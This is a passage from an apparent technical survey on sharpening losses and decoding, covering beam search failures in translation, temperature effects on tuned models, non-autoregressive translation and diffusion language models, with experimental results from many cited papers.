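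Sharpening each token has the opposite effect. Suppose every token of the good translation has one main alternative with a probability of about 0.35. With s = 2, the translation's probability rises from 0.00002 to 0.0017, while that of the empty output falls to about 0.00000002. The good translation is then about 90,000 times as likely as the empty output. A low temperature can therefore correct the model's mode, even though it leaves greedy output unchanged.

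A sharpening loss trains a model toward the mode of the data distribution. If no training sentence has an empty translation, the ideal solution gives empty outputs zero probability, however much the loss sharpens. Trained models give empty outputs some probability partly because they have not learned the data perfectly, and no loss guarantees that they will.

The most common output in the training data can also be an error. Suppose one translation in 10,000 is blank by mistake, and a long sentence has 100,000 valid translations, all about equally common. The blank is then the most common single output for that sentence, and sharpening whole outputs would favour it. Removing such errors from the training set is more reliable than relying on any loss to fix them. Liang and colleagues cite Ott and colleagues' finding that another kind of error, translations that copy the source sentence, contributes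 to the decline at wide beams.

The evidence on trained models is indirect. Shao and colleagues found higher BLEU at every beam width they tried, but their widest beam was eight, too narrow to expose many empty outputs. The student that Kim and Rush trained on beam outputs gave its greedy output an average probability of 16.9%. An empty output would need a high probability to exceed that, although a few short sentences may have raised the average. A direct test would be to run exact search on models that differ only in whether they were trained with a sharpening loss, and count the empty outputs.

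In open-ended text, the most probable output may be useless even when it isn't empty. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text DeGeneration*, asked GPT-2 to continue a news story about unicorns. With a beam of 32, it repeated the name of a university over and over. With a beam of 64 or more, it stopped immediately. They found that a phrase becomes more probable each time the model repeats it, so searching for probable text leads to loops. Human writing regularly includes words to which the model gives low probability, so the most probable story is not typical, and sharpening the model towards the data's mode would not make it typical.

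### Decoding tuned models

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning sharpen models, so the choice of decoder should matter less after such training. Talwar and colleagues' results on competition mathematics are consistent with this. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 gained 24 points for the base model Qwen2.5-7B but only 2 for its instruction-tuned version.

Reinforcement learning can leave a model similarly insensitive. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested a tuned Qwen3-4B on 120 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, with 256 attempts at each. The model solved 58.3% at temperature 0.4, 61.4% at 0.6 and 59.1% at 0.8, a range of less than four problems. The paper also combined the tuned model with its base model, sampling from the base model where the two agreed and taking the tuned model's most likely token where they disagreed. This solved 67.5%, more than the tuned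 model did at any single temperature it tried.

Temperature still matters a great deal when a task has one exact answer and a single wrong token can spoil it. In *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), Phi-4 had to turn tree-structured expressions into text and back. Greedy search was the most accurate at 35.7%, and accuracy fell to 30.7% at temperature 0.4 and 13.9% at temperature 1. Accuracy fell more on complex expressions. It went from 34.6% to 12.7% on those five levels deep, but stayed between 53% and 63% at every temperature on those two levels deep.

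Greedy search isn't always the best choice for a tuned model. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four models followed instructions best at intermediate temperatures. The best setting therefore depends on both the task and how sharp the model is.

There is less recent evidence on beam search itself. The closest comparison comes from Talwar and colleagues, who built a crude search that resembles beam search. It scored 6.9 points higher than ordinary sampling at the same low temperature with the base model, and 1.5 points higher with the instruction-tuned one. As in translation, the model that was already better with simple decoding gained less from search. But instruction tuning changes much more than sharpness, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from a sharper distribution.

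## Models that predict several tokens at once

An autoregressive model, the kind discussed so far, computes each token from the ones before it, which makes long outputs slow to generate. A non-autoregressive model predicts every token in a single pass, using only the prompt z:

p(x | z) = p(x₁ | z) × p(x₂ | z) × … × p(x_T | z)

When a model predicts several tokens at once, its most probable output of a given length is the most likely token at each position, so finding it takes no search. The weakness is that the model chooses each token independently of the others. Sharpening helps these models most, because the token choices don't need to be coordinated when a model always gives the same output.

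### The cost of independence

Suppose a sentence has three possible translations, where each letter is a token: AB with probability 0.4, and CD and ED with probability 0.3 each. The log-likelihood loss is a sum over positions, so a non-autoregressive model minimises it by matching the token frequencies at each position separately. The most common first token is A, at 0.4, and the most common second token is D, at 0.6. The model's most likely output is therefore AD, which is not one of the three translations.

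| Output | Data | Best solution, log-likelihood loss | Best solution, linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1 |
| CD | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0 |
| ED | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0 |
| AD | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| CB | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| EB | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |

Nearly half of the probability, 0.48, goes to mixtures of different translations. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Learning of Non-Autoregressive Transformers*, prove a limit on how well such a model can fit its data:

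KL divergence from data to model ≥ Σ H(x_t) − H(x)

H(x_t) is the entropy of the token at position t in the data, and H(x) is the entropy of whole outputs. The bound holds because the average log-likelihood loss at each position is at least the entropy of the tokens there, and subtracting H(x) from the total loss gives the divergence. The right-hand side, called the conditional total correlation, measures how strongly the tokens depend on one another given the prompt. In the example it is 1.09 + 0.67 − 1.09 = 0.67 nats. An autoregressive model has no such limit, so its divergence can reach zero.

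Huang and colleagues estimated the total correlation for four datasets and trained autoregressive and non-autoregressive models on each with the log-likelihood loss. On English–German translation, the total correlation was 2.50 bits, and the non-autoregressive model scored 15.3 BLEU below the autoregressive one. On a synthetic dataset with 0.92 bits, the gap was only 0.35 BLEU. The gap grew with the total correlation across all four datasets, though four is a small sample.

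No loss can lower this limit for a given dataset. A sharpening loss helps because its ideal solution leaves out much of the distribution. The linear loss is lowest for a one-hot distribution, which a non-autoregressive model can represent exactly. In the example, the linear loss is 0.60 for a model that always outputs AB and 0.83 for the one that matches the token frequencies.

### How little sharpening it takes

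The length-adjusted score p^(k/T) that Shao and colleagues use barely changes the ideal solution of an autoregressive model when k = 1 and outputs have 25 tokens. It can change that of a non-autoregressive model completely. Suppose that all translations of a sentence have T tokens and no two share a token at the same position. With k = 1, the score of a translation is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which never exceeds their ordinary average. The average score over the data is therefore at most

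(1/T) × Σ_t Σ_x d(x) p(x_t)

The token probabilities at each position add up to at most 1, so this cannot exceed the largest d(x). A model that always gives the most common translation reaches that maximum. A larger k lowers the score of every output with a probability between 0 and 1, so this one-hot solution remains the best.

Shared tokens can make the ideal solution drop the most common translation. In the example, CD and ED share their second token, and with k = 1 the ideal solution gives each of them a probability of 0.5. This removes the mixtures, but it also removes AB, the most common translation. AB becomes the best solution once k is above about 1.17. The theorem that the ideal solution keeps the order of the data doesn't apply here, because it assumes a model that can represent any distribution.

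Training can also fail to reach AB even when AB has the lowest loss. If training starts from the log-likelihood solution, the linear loss gives A a weight of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is A's frequency in the data times the model's probability of B in the next position. C and E each get 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If every token has its own logit, gradient training therefore lowers the probabilities of A and B and ends with C or E followed by D, which is a real translation but less common than AB.

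### Results in translation

Shao and colleagues tested their sharpening loss on three non-autoregressive models. The basic model predicts each position directly. CMLM, a conditional masked language model, learns by filling in hidden words of a translation, but in these tests it produced the whole sentence in one pass. CTC predicts a sequence twice as long as the source and then merges repeated tokens. Each model trained for 300,000 steps with the log-likelihood loss and 10,000 with the sharpening loss.

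| Model (BLEU) | English to German, log-likelihood | English to German, sharpening | German to English, log-likelihood | German to English, sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10.41 | 16.74 | 16.01 | 22.63 |
| CMLM | 11.22 | 20.45 | 15.26 | 19.11 |
| CTC | 16.98 | 23.34 | 20.53 | 26.68 |
| Autoregressive, beam of five | 27.57 | 27.78 | 31.21 | 31.33 |

The gains ranged from 3.9 to 9.2 points, while the autoregressive model gained at most 0.2 with beam search. From English to German, CMLM closed more than half the gap with the autoregressive model but was still 7.1 points behind. CTC, the best of the three, was 4.2 points behind, but all three translated about 15 times as fast as the autoregressive model.

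Some of the improvement may come from two other changes in the last 10,000 steps, which used batches four times as large and no label smoothing. The main comparison doesn't include a model that kept the log-likelihood loss under those settings, but the two changes are unlikely to account for nine points.

Shao and colleagues also varied k for CMLM. They measured confidence as the negative log-probability of the model's own output, and fluency as the perplexity of that output under a separate language model. Lower values are better for both.

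| k | Minus log-probability of output | Perplexity under a separate model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.57 | 939 |
| 2 | 13.72 | 481 |
| 3 | 10.09 | 316 |
| 5 | 6.85 | 214 |
| 8 | 4.88 | 219 |

Fluency improved with confidence up to k = 5, but from k = 5 to k = 8 only confidence increased. Perplexity does not measure whether a translation is accurate. At k = 8 the model gave its output a probability of only about 0.8% (if the logarithms are natural), so its distribution was still far from one-hot.

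### Simplifying the data instead

Most developers of non-autoregressive translation models keep the log-likelihood loss and change the data, using the sequence-level distillation described earlier with an autoregressive teacher.

Zhou, Gu and Neubig (2019), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation*, studied how distillation changes the training data. They built a training set in which every English sentence had a German, a Spanish and a French translation, with nothing to indicate which language to use. An autoregressive model usually kept to one language per sentence, while a non-autoregressive model mixed them. They measured the data's complexity by the average entropy of the target word given the source word. It was 3.67 for the full set, 3.30 with one translation picked at random for each sentence, and 2.64 for the teacher's translations. The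 original German data alone had an entropy of 3.12, higher than the teacher's data in all three languages, so distillation had also removed much of the variation within each language.

The gain depends on how the teacher decodes. On ordinary English–German data, the basic model scored 11.4 BLEU when it trained on human translations.

| Teacher's decoder | Complexity of the data | Student's BLEU |
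|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 3.62 | 6.6 |
| Sampling from the top 10 tokens | 2.41 | 14.6 |
| Greedy search | 1.96 | 18.9 |
| Beam search | 1.90 | 19.5 |

Sampled translations were worse training data than human ones, so a teacher helps here only if its decoder removes alternative translations. How simple the translations should be depends on the student. The basic model did best with a small teacher, whose translations were simpler and less faithful to the originals. The Levenshtein Transformer, a stronger student that edits its output over several passes, did best with the largest teacher.

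The distillation and sharpening-loss experiments used the same language pair and similar models. The distillation figures for CMLM come from *Mask-Predict* (2019), which introduced that model.

| English to German, one pass (BLEU) | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model, distillation | 11.4 | 19.5 | 8.1 |
| Basic model, sharpening loss | 10.4 | 16.7 | 6.3 |
| CMLM, distillation | 10.6 | 18.1 | 7.4 |
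| CMLM, sharpening loss | 11.2 | 20.5 | 9.2 |

Neither method is clearly better. Distillation requires a teacher model to translate the whole training set, but it gives the student complete, consistent sentences to learn from. The loss avoids that step, but the model must converge on one translation using its own mixed-up predictions. Shao and colleagues deliberately avoided distillation, so their results don't show whether using both methods would help more than using one. The combined gain would probably be less than the sum of the separate gains, since both methods remove the same alternatives.

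More passes, in which the model masks its least certain tokens and predicts them again, help at least as much as either method. With ten passes, CMLM scored 24.6 on human data and 27.0 on distilled data. In *Mask-Predict*, repeated tokens, a common symptom of mixing, fell from 16.7% of the distilled model's output after one pass to 1.1% after four.

### Certainty in diffusion language models

Masked diffusion language models apply this procedure to general text. The output starts as a row of masks. In each pass, the model predicts a distribution for every masked position, and the decoder fills in some of them. Tokens filled in during the same pass are predicted independently, so they can combine parts of different phrases. *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the example "San York", a blend of San Diego and New York.

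To limit such errors, decoders commonly commit only to tokens whose probability is above a threshold. The total correlation of a group of tokens, which measures their dependence, is at most the sum of their entropies minus the largest one, so tokens that the model is nearly certain of can depend on each other only slightly. Uncertain tokens may also be independent, however. Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* that the separate predictions bound the dependence without determining it.

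A sharper model passes the threshold at more positions and needs fewer passes. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *dParallel*, train for this directly with what they call certainty-forcing distillation. They first have LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open diffusion model, answer mathematics problems, and they discard the wrong answers, which leaves about 92,000. The model then trains on these answers with the loss

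−log p(x_t) + β × H(p_t)

averaged over masked positions, where H(p_t) is the entropy of the prediction. The entropy term applies only where the model's top choice is already correct. It is the confidence penalty with the sign reversed, so the method combines distillation with a sharpening loss.

| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Original: passes, accuracy | Threshold only: passes, accuracy | dParallel: passes, accuracy |
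|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256, 75.7% | 72, 75.5% | 30, 76.1% |
| MATH | 256, 33.5% | 97, 33.2% | 46, 31.5% |
| HumanEval | 256, 38.4% | 77, 37.2% | 33, 40.2% |
| MBPP | 256, 42.4% | 68, 41.6% | 24, 40.8% |

On GSM8K, the model ran 8.5 times as fast as the original. A threshold without training made the original 3.6 times as fast, so training contributed a further factor of about 2.4. Both parts of the loss matter. Without the entropy term, the model took 53 passes and scored 73.5%. With only the entropy term, it took 23 passes, but accuracy fell to 57.8%.

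*LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes the use of a similar entropy term at a larger scale, in a 100-billion-parameter diffusion model. Training with this term raised the model's speed from 383 to 535 tokens per second. Two autoregressive models of similar size reached 256 and 237.

Other methods sharpen the model through the choice of training target. In *TAD* (2026), training LLaDA-8B on single reference tokens let it finalise 4.34 tokens per pass on MATH with 40.3% accuracy. Training it on a teacher's full distributions gave 2.08 tokens per pass and 41.4% accuracy. *CForce* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model's early predictions to match its later ones. Its loss includes a reverse KL divergence, which penalises the model for putting probability on tokens that are unlikely under the target and so favours the target's most likely tokens. Because this can make a model settle too early, the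 method weights this term by the confidence of the later prediction. On one model, tokens per pass rose from 6.94 to 9.08 and average accuracy from 85.6% to 86.4%.

The choice of divergence may matter less than the rest of the training. *d3LLM* (2026) reports that an older distillation method generated 4.53 tokens per pass on GSM8K with the reverse divergence and 4.29 with the ordinary one, and accuracy differed by half a point. The paper's own method generated 9.11 tokens per pass with 73.1% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for the original model at one token per pass.

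### Speed and variety

The main results for dParallel include no measure of diversity, and a test with one correct answer per question would not reveal a loss of it. Studies of decoding suggest that such a loss is a risk. *DiLaDiff* (2026) reports that when the decoder fixed the most confident tokens first, the entropy of a small model's samples fell from about 5.40 to 5.00, and another small model began repeating words such as "the". *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026) cites a finding that decoding in order of confidence gains less from repeated attempts, as measured by pass@k, than decoding from left to right. The proposed reason is that the decoder postpones uncertain words, such as those that determine the method, until the surrounding text leaves only one option.

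Sharpening may do less damage if it starts after the model has chosen its first tokens. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary distillation with an objective that favours the teacher's most probable outputs. That objective gave higher entropy than ordinary distillation while every token was still masked, and much lower entropy afterwards. However, the paper measured the entropy of predictions, not the variety of finished answers.

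Fast generation doesn't have to reduce variety if the output is determined by something other than token sampling. Continuous diffusion models start from random noise instead of masks. In the two-token example, a model could turn 40% of noise values into AB, 30% into CD and 30% into ED. Each noise value would determine both tokens, so the model could predict them independently and all three translations would keep their frequencies. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a four-step student model matched its 256-step teacher in both pass@8 and the Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different answers.
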